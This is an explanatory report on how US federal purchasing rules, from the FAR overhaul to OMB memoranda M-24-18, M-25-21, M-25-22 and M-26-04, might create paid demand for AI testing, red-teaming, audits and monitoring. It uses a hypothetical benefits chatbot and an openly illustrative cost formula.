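# Government procurement requirements as a source of demand for AI assurance and safety tools

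## Governments as buyers of AI, and what AI assurance means

Government procurement is the formal process public agencies use to buy goods and services from outside suppliers. In the United States, a growing part of what they buy is artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that matches faces at airports, sorts claims, drafts text or answers the public's questions. Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

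A government agency that buys AI can use the contract to require the seller to test the system, disclose its known faults, secure it against attack, or show every month that it still performs. AI assurance is work that produces this kind of evidence about whether an AI system does what its seller claims and is safe enough for its use.

Safety work is often underpaid because ordinary customers cannot see its quality. Two chatbots can look alike in a sales demonstration even if only one developer spent months hunting for failures, so customers have little reason to pay more for that developer's product. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), notes that people who must decide whether to trust an AI system often lack the information or specialist knowledge to check what others claim about it. A large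 buyer that demands evidence before signing might change this, because the evidence would help decide who wins the contract. But it might change very little if developers hand over results from tests they would have run anyway. It is therefore unclear whether, and how much, purchasing requirements have created customers who pay for safety work.

The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, according to the General Services Administration (GSA), its central purchasing agency. Estimates of how much goes to AI vary. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024) cites a figure of over $2 billion for fiscal year 2022, covering contracts for services that rely on AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found 806 contracts that mention AI or machine learning by name, worth about $536 million in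 total since 2005, with over half of that spent in 2022. CSET expected its figure to be too low, since AI is often one component of a larger service. Both counts are several years old, and neither separates out spending on testing.

### How an agency buys a chatbot

Suppose a federal benefits agency wants a chatbot that answers claimants' questions and helps them fill out forms. Such a purchase is plausible, since GAO lists the analysis of veterans' benefit claims among current federal uses of AI.

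The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2023) describes how federal agencies ordinarily buy goods and services. The agency first works out what it needs, which officials call its requirements, and chooses a method of purchase. If it wants a new contract worth more than $25,000 (the threshold in 2023), it normally posts a solicitation on a public website, SAM.gov. The solicitation describes what the agency wants to buy, how and by when companies must respond, and how the agency will choose among them. Agency staff judge the companies' offers by the criteria in the solicitation and usually award the contract to one firm. The agency then administers the contract by monitoring performance, paying invoices and agreeing any changes. Because staff apply the published criteria, a safety test that isn't in the solicitation is unlikely to determine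 who wins.

Contracts often include options, which let the agency extend the work for further periods on terms already agreed. HigherGov (2026), a website that compiles federal contract data, lists a typical example from outside AI. GSA's communications office placed an order in May 2026 that currently ends in May 2027 but could run until May 2031. The order is worth "up to" $6.1 million. This is the contract ceiling, the most the agency may spend, and actual spending can be much lower.

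The benefits agency may never write a full solicitation, because it can order from the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's list of commercial products and services from many vendors. GSA runs the competition to get onto the list, and agencies then order at or below the listed price, which spares them most of the work of a separate procurement. In August 2025 GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, three AI products that can hold a conversation or draft text. Each is built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on very large amounts of text. Because many agencies order from the Schedule, a safety condition that GSA attaches to it can affect many purchases at once, whereas a condition in the benefits agency's own solicitation affects one.

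The company that signs the contract often did not make the product. It may be a reseller, or an integrator that assembles a working system from other companies' parts. In April 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, took up a one-year option for Microsoft products worth up to $17.3 million. HigherGov lists the seller as Carahsoft, a reseller working through the Schedule. CSET notes that any contractor can use Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to fulfil a contract, and the top AI vendor in its data was an integrator, ECS Federal, with more than $78 million over four contracts. GSA has tried to shorten the chain through its OneGov programme, in which it negotiates directly with manufacturers on behalf of the whole government, though agencies can still place these orders through resellers.

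For the chatbot, this means the agency may have a contract with a reseller or integrator, while the evidence about the model is held by a developer that has no contract with the agency. Lawyers usually address this with a flowdown clause, which requires the main contractor to impose the same terms on its subcontractors, but the developer may not accept them.

### Who writes the rules

Congress sets the legal framework for federal purchasing and has long used purchasing to pursue other policy goals. For example, one statute sets a government-wide goal that small businesses receive 23% of the value of prime contracts, which agencies sign directly with suppliers. Congress's AI laws often instruct other bodies to act. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, to issue guidance. OMB's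 memoranda set rules for how agencies use and buy AI, but they bind vendors only when an agency turns them into contract terms.

The main purchasing rulebook is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). It is written by the FAR Council, which consists of OMB's procurement policy office, the Defense Department, GSA and NASA (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026). GSA and the Defense Department also issue supplements with their own clauses. Since September 2025, the administration has called the Defense Department the Department of War, a secondary title that President Trump created by executive order (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War*, 2025). Changing the legal name requires an act of Congress, which the department requested in April 2026.

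These rules are being rewritten. In 2025 the FAR Council published shorter model text for each part of the FAR. Nearly all agencies adopted it before formal rulemaking through class deviations, which are approved departures from the regulations for a whole class of contracts. Formal rulemaking began in June 2026, when OMB (2026) announced the first of three packages of proposed rules. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley, reports that by late September the Council had opened eight of twelve planned rulemakings and had given no date for final versions. Agencies are therefore still buying under temporary text.

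Two of the proposals could affect AI conditions. One would move the procedures for ordering from the Schedule out of the FAR and into GSA's own supplement, giving GSA more control over the list on which the main commercial chatbots already appear. Under the other, which Wiley describes in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, the Council would periodically ask the public whether clauses that no statute or executive order requires should expire. A FAR clause on AI testing would face that review unless Congress or the president had ordered it, and how long the clause will last matters to a company deciding whether to hire testers or build a testing product.

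### What AI assurance consists of

Assurance as a paid service comes from accounting, where an auditor examines a company's accounts so that investors need not take the company's word for them. DSIT, the British technology ministry, defines assurance similarly in its *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, as measuring and evaluating whether an AI system meets relevant criteria, such as a regulation or a technical standard, and communicating the result. CDEI borrows the accountants' requirements for an assurance engagement, which are a defined subject, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence, a conclusion and three parties. One party is responsible for the subject, a practitioner examines it, and a user relies on the findings. In the chatbot purchase, the developer is responsible for the model, a tester is the practitioner and the benefits agency is the user.

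The work takes several forms, and one purchase can call for more than one of them.

| Form | What people do | What it could mean for the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The developer describes the model's training, known risks and test results, often in a model card or system card | A list of the benefit rules on which the chatbot gave unreliable answers |
| Testing | Testers measure performance against a target fixed in advance | The share of correct answers to 1,000 questions from past claimants |
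| Red-teaming | Testers deliberately try to make the system fail or misbehave | Attempts to extract another claimant's records |
| Audit | A reviewer checks a system or a company's procedures against rules | A comparison of the answers given to English and Spanish speakers |
| Certification | An independent body attests that a product or organisation met a standard | A certificate covering the vendor's security controls |
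| Monitoring | Staff or software track the system while the public uses it | An alert when errors rise after a model update |

These forms differ in how much they leave to judgement. CDEI places impact assessment at one end of the range and formal verification at the other. In an impact assessment, officials try to anticipate harms that nobody can yet observe. Canada's version, which is mandatory for government departments, has 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a system satisfies a stated requirement. This works only where people can state the requirement exactly, and CDEI notes that it cannot guarantee that a system's outputs are fair. Most of what a benefits agency would want to know about a chatbot falls between the two. The agency can measure how often the answers are right, but somebody has to decide, as a matter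 of policy, how many wrong answers claimants should have to tolerate before a tester can report a pass or a fail.

It also matters who does the assurance work. A developer's own staff know the model best and have full access to it, but the responsible party and the practitioner are then the same company, so the agency is again relying on the seller's claims, though with more detail to support them. The cost is also included in the developer's payroll, where it is hard to tell new safety work from old.

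Spending on an outside firm is easier to see in the accounts because the firm sends an invoice. A firm that is independent of both seller and buyer and checks a product or supplier against a standard is called a third-party assessor. The value of its findings depends on its competence and its access to information. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledges that the quality of the services on sale is unclear and that assessors report too little access to information about the systems they examine, partly because their clients fear exposing commercial secrets. An assessor's independence can also be unclear. A press release, *Carahsoft's Scale AI GenAI Platform and Advanced Test & Evaluation Capabilities Now Available* (2026), announced that agencies could order testing services from the company Scale AI through Carahsoft's Schedule contract. The same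 listing includes Scale's own generative AI platform, so an agency can buy both the AI and the means of checking it from one vendor.

Government laboratories are the remaining source. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead the measurement work in a national assurance consortium, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, an article from the technology trade association techUK. A government laboratory has no product to sell and may get access that a private firm would not. But taxpayers fund it directly, so its testing can make a purchase safer without creating demand for private assurance firms.

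### Where a requirement could enter the chatbot purchase

The benefits agency can ask for evidence at several stages. While planning, it can decide that answering accurately about its own rules matters more than conversing fluently, and ask vendors what test results they already have. In the solicitation, it can require each company to submit documentation and run its chatbot on the same set of claimants' questions, and state that the results will count towards the award. The contract can then require the winner to pay for an outside red team before launch, report errors monthly and repeat the tests whenever the developer replaces the underlying model. A year later, the agency can decline its option to extend the contract if the error rate has risen.

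Agencies struggle with nearly all of these steps. Officials told GAO that they had difficulty getting data scientists and other technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals, and without such experts, more test results may not help an agency judge a proposal. *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (Autio, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) reports that purchasing processes rarely take performance and evaluation into account. It draws on only 11 interviews with public servants and two workshops, and Google Cloud, itself a vendor, funded the work. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues reached a similar view from their own interviews. They found the period after the award especially weak, because procurement processes do not usually provide for the continuous monitoring that AI needs. FedScoop reported that GAO examined 44 AI contracts and agreements and found that the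 agencies it selected were not systematically collecting lessons from them, so a contracting officer may never learn of a test that worked well in an earlier purchase.

An agency can also acquire AI without setting out to buy it. For example, a vendor might offer to switch on an AI assistant in case-management software that a benefits agency already pays for. GAO found cases in which companies introduced AI capabilities to agencies that had set no requirement for AI. In such a case, unless the existing contract already covers new AI features, the agency has no solicitation to write conditions into and no rival offers to compare.

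## How a contract requirement turns into paid safety work

Suppose the benefits agency's solicitation requires the chatbot to correctly answer at least 950 of 1,000 questions from past claimants. An outside firm has to run the test before launch and after every change of model, and the agency may withhold payment if the chatbot falls short. The winning vendor pays a testing firm $200,000, learns that the chatbot gives wrong answers about survivors' benefits, and has its engineers fix them. If the vendor would not have done this for its other customers, the requirement has created additional demand, meaning spending on safety work that would not otherwise have happened.

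For a contract requirement to produce new safety work, officials must write it down and make it specific enough to test. Someone must check whether the vendor met it, and the vendor must stand to lose money if it failed. The vendor must then spend money on compliance, including on work it was not already doing. If any of these steps fails, the agency may get no new safety work.

### How each step can fail

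Officials may leave the requirement out because they do not think of the purchase as AI. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues found that federal laws and orders define AI in different ways. They cite NASA's inspector general, who found that staff reported AI according to their own understanding of the term. They also suspect that some employees might avoid the label because it would require them to analyse bias, which they do not know how to do. Local governments may also acquire AI without the usual solicitation, according to *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, an article in Tech Policy Press.

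Habit can also keep new requirements out of contracts. In *Provide Authority and Resources to Promote Responsible Procurement Innovation for AI* (2024), the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts set up to advise the president, describes contracting officers as wary of anything unfamiliar. They fear that a losing bidder will challenge the award or that the public will blame them for wasted money, so they tend to reuse procedures that have worked before. An officer who has never put a red-teaming clause in a contract therefore has some reason to leave it out.

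A written requirement can still be too vague to test. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) write in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that many rules call for fairness and accountability but define no test, so they "produce commitments rather than findings". The paper comes from the non-profit arm of Eticas, which sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements.

An exact number in a contract can also be a poor test of safety. Eticas audited a system that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk. Its reported score was 0.94 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. But caseworkers received alerts only for children in the top 5% of risk scores, and at that cut-off the system caught 73% of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. It scored the rest as not at risk. The system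 would have met a contract requirement of 0.9 on the ranking measure, and the vendor would have had no reason to spend money on reducing the number of children it missed.

Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues report that agencies are short of experts who can check whether a product meets a requirement, so they rely heavily on vendors to decide how to evaluate it and to carry out the evaluation. GSA's own guidance describes a widely used approach in which the contractor proposes the performance measures. Agencies do this because they cannot easily write measures for a solution they have not yet seen, but it lets the contractor choose a test that its product already passes. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, note that procurement law generally allows only losing competitors to challenge a contracting decision, so a claimant whom the chatbot misinforms usually has no standing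 to contest the agency's decision to buy it.

A vendor that fails the check may face no penalty. The agency can decline its next option to extend the contract, but ending a contract early brings political and legal risk and may interrupt a service that people already use. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues say that the government usually wants unambiguous performance terms and sends several formal warnings before it ends a contract for poor performance. They expect agencies without such terms to tolerate a weak AI system rather than cancel it. A smaller penalty might be more credible. For example, the benefits agency could withhold a month's fee and keep the chatbot running.

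Even a vendor that faces a real penalty needs money to pay for the work. If the cheapest acceptable bid wins, a company that includes careful testing in its price is at a disadvantage. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes lowest-price selection as the general federal rule until December 2018, even for information technology. Federal technology budgets also tend to be planned around a large initial outlay and low running costs, which is a poor fit for monitoring that must be funded for as long as the system runs. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend including the cost of evaluation in the deployment budget.

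They saw what happens without such funding when they assessed thirteen AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific with the German development agency GIZ. The development teams willingly gave access to their code and data. But carrying out every recommendation earned a team no certificate and no advantage in later procurement, so whether teams fixed the problems depended on their own commitment and resources.

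Finally, the requirement has to lead to work the vendor would not have done otherwise. If the agency asks for a system card that the developer has already published, the vendor only has to attach a file. An invoice from a testing firm is better evidence of new work, but the vendor might have bought the same test anyway to satisfy a bank or its own lawyers.

### How much money could reach safety work

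A simple formula helps to show how these steps combine. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, and comes from no published source:

D = S × c × a × n

D is additional demand per year, and the other letters stand for the quantities in the table. The values are guesses at a plausible range, except for the low figure for S, which comes from the estimate of over $2 billion for fiscal year 2022. Even that starting point is uncertain, because NAIAC gives $3.3 billion for 2022, although both estimates cite the same page of Stanford's AI Index. The high figure for S allows for growth since 2022.

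| Factor | Meaning | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Government spending on AI in a year | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| c | Share of that spending to which the requirement applies | 10% | 60% |
| a | Share of the contract price that goes to assurance | 1% | 5% |
| n | Share of the assurance spending that is new | 10% | 50% |
| D | Additional demand | $200,000 | $150 million |

In the low case, the requirement applies to $200 million of contracts. Vendors spend $2 million of that on assurance, of which $200,000 is new spending, the price of the single chatbot test described above. In the high case, the requirement applies to $6 billion of contracts, and vendors spend $300 million of that on assurance, of which $150 million is new. The new spending would pay for about 500 specialists at $300,000 a year each.

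The high result is 750 times the low one, although no single factor differs by more than six times, because the factors are multiplied. This also means that if any factor is zero, the result is zero. For example, if vendors only hand over documents they already have, n is zero, and the result stays at zero however much government spending on AI grows.

Officials have the most control over c, which they can raise by attaching a condition to GSA's Schedule. They can influence a by asking for outside tests instead of written assurances. They can hardly observe n, because it depends on what the vendor would have done without the requirement.

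The formula is wrong in at least two ways, one that makes its estimate of demand too high and one that makes it too low. It treats assurance as a share of every contract's price, but a vendor can test a model once and show the report to twenty agencies, so spending may not grow in step with sales. It also leaves out demand from outside the government. The requirement will create more demand than the formula counts if a vendor improves the product for all its customers, or if hospitals and insurers start asking for the report that the benefits agency received.

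### Comply, build a separate version, or leave

Some requirements, such as a duty to report errors every month, affect only one contract. Others would force the vendor to change a product it sells to everybody. For example, if an agency wants a model that refuses certain requests, the developer might have to retrain and retest its model. This cost is fixed, so it is the same whether the government buys a hundred licences or a million.

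The vendor will compare that cost with the profit at stake in its government sales. If the profit is larger, it can afford to comply. Otherwise, it can give up the business or look for a cheaper way to keep it, usually by building a separate version for the government. A vendor that could afford to change its main product may still be better off building a separate version if that costs less or if commercial customers would dislike the change.

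If a contract has a ceiling of $200 million and an assumed profit margin of 10% before compliance costs, the vendor can earn at most $20 million over the life of the contract. If the agency orders only $50 million of work, the profit is $5 million. The costs in the next table are also illustrative.

| Cost of changing the product for everyone | Cost of a separate government version | Vendor's choice if the agency spends $200 million | Vendor's choice if the agency spends $50 million |
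|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $10 million | Change the product | Change the product |
| $30 million | $10 million | Build a separate version | Leave |
| $30 million | $25 million | Leave | Leave |

A vendor that expects an agency to order little will treat the contract as small, even if the announced ceiling is high. The agency therefore has a reason to commit to a minimum order when it asks for something expensive.

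A vendor that refuses the terms may also lose more than the profit on one contract, because it might miss sales to other agencies or to private companies that copy the government's choices. *Demand, public procurement and transformation* (Edler, 2023) describes a survey of 800 suppliers to the British public sector. Of the firms that first sold an innovation to a public body, almost 80% went on to sell it to other public customers, 55% sold it to private ones and 25% sold it abroad. These firms had something new that at least one buyer wanted, so they might have found further customers without the government's help. Even several such contracts may not justify changing the main product if government sales are a small part of a developer's revenue.

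If the vendor changes the product for everyone, private users also benefit from the test the government required. If it builds a separate version for the government, testers and engineers still get paid, but the public keeps using the old one. If it withdraws, the agency has to buy from another supplier, whose product might be less safe.

### What economists and lawyers expect from public purchasing

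The idea that governments can shape technology through what they buy is much older than the current interest in AI. *Public procurement and innovation* (Edler and Georghiou, 2007) argued that demand is a major source of innovation that governments had neglected, and presented public procurement as a key part of any policy that works through demand. Such purchases raise the reward for having developed something new, whereas paying for research directly, through grants or tax credits, lowers the cost of developing it.

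Edler gives three reasons for a government to act as a customer in this way. Markets can fail to take up a useful innovation, for example because early buyers have to work out how to use it and later buyers benefit without sharing that work. The government may have a goal of its own, such as cutting emissions, that the market is reaching too slowly. And a country whose buyers adopt things early may end up with stronger suppliers. The point about early buyers applies well to AI assurance, because the first agency to commission a test of benefits chatbots has to work out what to ask and how to mark the answers, and every later agency can copy its method.

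The evidence that procurement requirements encourage innovation is positive but modest. One of the better tests is a study of Germany, which in 2009 began to let agencies specify innovative features as selection criteria. Firms that won such contracts became somewhat more innovative, mostly through small improvements. Ordinary tenders had no detectable relationship with innovation. Reviewers disagree about the size of the effect. *Public Procurement as an Innovation Policy* (Chiappinelli, Giuffrida and Spagnolo, 2023), a review of the research, describes it as robust but small, while Edler cites the same study as evidence of a considerable effect.

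The review also mentions a study of Chinese facial recognition companies. After winning government contracts, they innovated more for both government and commercial customers. This is evidence that public contracts can change what AI companies build, although these companies built surveillance technology, not safety tools.

The German result gives reason to doubt that a safety clause will transform the market. The researchers define public procurement of innovation as ordering something that does not yet exist. An agency that picks a commercial chatbot from GSA's list and attaches a testing clause is closer to making an ordinary purchase. A clause would be closer to the cases in which economists have found an effect if it asked for a kind of evidence nobody can yet produce, such as a reliable test of whether a chatbot will reveal one claimant's records to another.

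Buying safety work raises two problems that economists study in research contracts. The buyer cannot easily observe how hard a supplier tried, so it may pay for effort the supplier never made. And if the result is useful to only one buyer, that buyer can drive down the price once the work is done, so a supplier who foresees this will invest less (the hold-up problem). Private firms should therefore be more willing to invest in methods for extracting private data from a chatbot, which have many likely customers, than in test questions about one agency's benefit rules, which have only one.

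One remedy for hold-up is to promise a follow-on contract to a supplier whose solution proves valuable. Chiappinelli and colleagues find theoretical support for this, but warn that it can lead the government to overpay and can shut out new companies.

The legal scholars Mulligan and Bamberger argue that an agency that buys a machine-learning system is also making policy, usually without noticing. The designer has to decide what the system should predict, which data it should learn from, and whether wrongly flagging someone is worse than wrongly missing someone. Their main example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. A defendant challenged its use up to the state's supreme court, but the courts never established how the software took gender into account. All the evidence suggests that the state had left that decision to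 the vendor.

In one study, researchers requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction could provide both the algorithm and details of its development, and most had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how to measure its success.

The two scholars call this a "procurement mindset" and want agencies to treat these purchases as policy decisions, with expert analysis and public participation. Agencies would draw on shared government centres of technical expertise, and designers would make a system's built-in value judgements visible to the staff who use it. This would be slower than ordinary purchasing, but it affects whether a requirement can create safety work, because an agency that lets the vendor decide what counts as success also lets the vendor set the requirement.

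### The case for using procurement to promote AI safety

Supporters of this approach include civil-liberties advocates, auditors and some people from the AI industry. NAIAC again calls procurement a "powerful policy lever" for making AI accountable and trustworthy. Its members at the time included executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and the founder of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Some of these companies would have to meet new requirements, and at least one could profit from them.

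Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, propose that agencies send companies a standard questionnaire on responsible AI when planning a purchase. A company that knows it will have to answer questions about bias testing can begin the work before it bids, and companies that lose the contract will have done some of it too. They add that officials would need training to use the answers, since otherwise the questionnaire would just be more paperwork.

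The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbied for the AI security provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. It predicts that the provision will "create market incentives for vendors to prioritize security-by-design principles", which means building security in from the start.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard make the strongest claim, that the ability to test AI grows only where someone pays for it. Across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia, they counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments in ten years, while researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Every audit and assessment in their own record happened because a development bank or agency chose to fund it, not because a law or funding condition required it. Their own projects were cheap and used published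 methods, so they blame the shortage on a lack of paying customers. They appeal mainly to philanthropic and development funders, but say the same conditions would work in a procurement contract, making each large purchase a "demand signal" for local evaluators.

This explanation fits the facts they present, but others might too. Their projects cost little partly because Eticas had already done several hundred audits and assessments elsewhere. A country without a firm that experienced might get poor audits for some years after it began to require them.

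Medical journals decided in 2005 to publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance, and registrations on the main American site tripled within two years. This is good evidence that a gatekeeper can change behaviour quickly. But a contracting officer cannot check whether a chatbot is safe as quickly as an editor can check whether a trial has a registration number.

### Could compliance displace better safety work?

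People who can find serious faults in an AI model are scarce. If a developer has ten of them and assigns four to filling in agencies' forms, the government's requirement might make the model less safe, even though the developer's recorded spending on assurance would rise. In the formula, this would be a negative n.

A penalty can make matters worse, because a vendor that loses money whenever a test reveals a fault has a reason to choose lenient tests. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues quote a participant in a GAO forum who described a similar incentive. The participant said that some organisations avoid collecting data on race or sex because the findings might expose them to discrimination claims, and that they consider it safest not to know.

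Supporters can reply that both problems depend on how officials write the terms. Chiappinelli and colleagues report that economists generally advise buyers to specify what a product must do and leave the method to the supplier. Under such terms, a developer could use its best testers in whatever way found the most faults. The agency could also pay separately for an outside red team, so that the vendor does not bear the cost of a thorough search, and penalize the vendor only for faults it knew about and did not fix. An outside team would draw less on the developer's staff, although it would compete for the same scarce specialists.

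This approach is reasonable in principle but hard to carry out, because the agency must know enough about AI to say what the product should do. The economic research can't settle the matter either, because it mostly measures patents, new products and sales. A developer could do well on all of these while its safety staff spent their time on paperwork.

### Do heavy terms favour large incumbents?

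The cost of meeting a requirement often does not depend on the size of the contract. If testing and documentation cost $2 million, that is 1% of a $200 million contract and 40% of a $5 million one. A large company can also spread the cost over many contracts and already employs lawyers who know the rules. A start-up might therefore decide not to bid, even if its model is safer.

Research on procurement gives this objection some support. The US Air Force ran two versions of a programme that buys research from small businesses. In the conventional version, it told firms what it wanted, and in the open version, it invited them to propose their own ideas. Firms that won awards under the open version later attracted more venture capital and filed more patents. Chiappinelli and colleagues report no such benefit from the conventional version, which tended to favour firms that already held awards.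 They also cite a study of environmental procurement in which winning a contract led small firms to introduce greener products but had no significant effect on larger ones. If AI suppliers are similar, terms that deter small firms would exclude the companies most likely to respond.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want the burden of evaluation to be proportionate to a system's power over people, so a tool that summarises meetings would need far less testing than one that decides benefit claims. They also favour published test methods that anyone can reuse. A small firm would then pay to run a test but would not have to invent one.

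NAIAC prefers more flexible contracts. The Defense Department can use "other transactions", agreements outside the FAR that attract companies unwilling to accept the government's usual accounting and intellectual-property terms. Its Tradewind programme typically awards agreements for AI prototypes within 30 to 60 days, and the department can try a product before committing to a larger purchase, so a small company can compete by showing that its system works. The committee acknowledges that such agreements are less transparent and may lack some of the taxpayer protections in ordinary contracts. They also weaken the purchasing rules as a source of demand for safety work, because a testing clause in the FAR would not automatically apply to them and officials would have to negotiate the same condition each time.

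## What White House guidance tells agencies to ask AI vendors for

OMB has issued four memoranda since September 2024 that affect what agencies ask AI vendors for. It withdrew the first after about six months. The three in force are M-25-21 on how agencies use AI, M-25-22 on how they buy it, and M-26-04 on buying large language models. The benefits agency would have to consult all three before buying its chatbot.

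### The withdrawn terms on red-teaming

The Biden administration's memorandum M-24-18 contained the most explicit terms on safety testing. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, keeps the text as *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (2024). When an agency bought a general-purpose generative AI system for use across several offices, the contract had to require the vendor to document its tests before and after launch, the results of any red-teaming, and what it had done about the problems it found. OMB encouraged agencies to ask for information about nine categories of risk, including chemical and biological hazards, invented facts, and privacy and security violations.

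For AI that affected people's rights or safety, the White House (2024) also told agencies to ask vendors, where practicable, to promise to disclose serious malfunctions within 72 hours or another period suited to their severity.

Even these terms did not require a vendor to hire an outside red team, since it had to hand over third-party results only if it had some. HackerOne, which sells red-teaming, still welcomed the memorandum. Its *New Guidance for Federal AI Procurement Embraces Red Teaming* presents the terms as matching the company's own suggestions. So at least one seller thought the wording worth asking for, though this is not evidence that it gained customers.

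The red-teaming terms in OMB's 2024 memorandum on AI acquisition applied to most purchases for only 11 days. New solicitations had to comply from March 23, 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's law firm alert *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition* (2024), and OMB rescinded the memorandum on April 3. Contracts for AI that affected rights or safety had an earlier deadline, in December 2024.

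### What agencies owe for high-impact AI

The Trump administration kept much of the earlier approach to risk. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses qualify, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who receives benefits.

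The benefits chatbot is a borderline case. The list of presumed uses includes people's ability to apply for critical federal benefits, and a chatbot that helps them fill out forms could well affect that ability. But because a caseworker decides each claim, an official might conclude that the chatbot's answers are not a principal basis for any decision. The official would have to put this conclusion in writing for the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency would have to publish a summary.

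If the agency treats the chatbot as high-impact, it must test the chatbot before launch in a way that reflects expected real-world results. Because agencies often cannot inspect a commercial model's code or training data, OMB lets them query the system and study the answers, or send test data to the vendor and collect the results.

The agency must also complete an impact assessment. It covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data behind it, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and when staff will reassess it. A reviewer who took no part in the development must comment. OMB calls this an independent review, but the reviewer works inside the agency. A named official also signs to accept the risk. After launch, staff must monitor the system for harm and give people affected by its decisions a chance to appeal, where appropriate. They must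 also train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, and collect feedback from users.

Besides deciding that a use is not high-impact, agencies can avoid these practices in two ways. They can run a pilot of limited scale and duration, which the chief AI officer must certify. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. Without an exemption or waiver, an agency had to have the practices in place by April 3, 2026, or stop using the system.

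Civil servants do most of this work. It can make a chatbot safer without anyone paying a testing firm, and vendors are involved mainly when the agency needs information or access that only they can provide.

### Contract terms on testing

The companion memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), affects vendors more directly. Since September 30, 2025, it has applied to new solicitations and to options that agencies exercise on existing contracts. It covers AI systems in general, not only high-impact ones, but excludes common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

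While comparing offers, the benefits agency must test the proposed chatbots "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must let it monitor and evaluate the chosen chatbot regularly, for example every quarter. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use test data that it defines, that resembles real use and that the vendor cannot see. Staff might write 1,000 questions based on past claims, keep them secret and rerun them each quarter.

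This term is more likely than any other in the current guidance to create new work, because a developer cannot meet it with results it has already published. Someone has to write the questions, mark the answers and look into the failures, but OMB does not say that this should be an outside firm. The agency can do the work itself or let the vendor run the tests, as long as the agency watches closely and receives enough detail to reproduce the results "if practicable". Unlike M-24-18, M-25-22 does not mention testing by others on an agency's behalf, though nothing in it stops an agency from hiring a tester.

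Some useful terms are optional. OMB encourages agencies to require that vendors correct unacceptable behaviour, meet a performance standard before they release a new version, and go back to the old version if the new one falls short. The guidance no longer includes the 72-hour incident term or the red-teaming documents.

Officials presented the April 2025 changes as a way to speed up AI adoption. In a White House (2025) announcement, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed agencies' slow progress largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

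### The Unbiased AI Principles

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which concerns political bias in the language models that agencies buy. The order singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most destructive ideologies that can distort a model's output. In December 2025 OMB turned the order into instructions for agencies in M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

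The order sets two Unbiased AI Principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully. It must give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its outputs, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

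The order, as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), gives DEI as its example of a dogma. OMB left out the example when it restated the principle.

For a benefits agency's chatbot, truth-seeking matters more than ideological neutrality. A wrong answer about survivors' benefits is a factual error, and few claimants will ask about politics. OMB makes a similar point about a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

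M-26-04 applies to every large language model an agency buys, whatever the intended use, and agencies must also ask about models built into other software. Every solicitation or order for a language model since December 11, 2025 must include terms on the two principles. Agencies should add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before exercising an option. They had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, which must include a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles.

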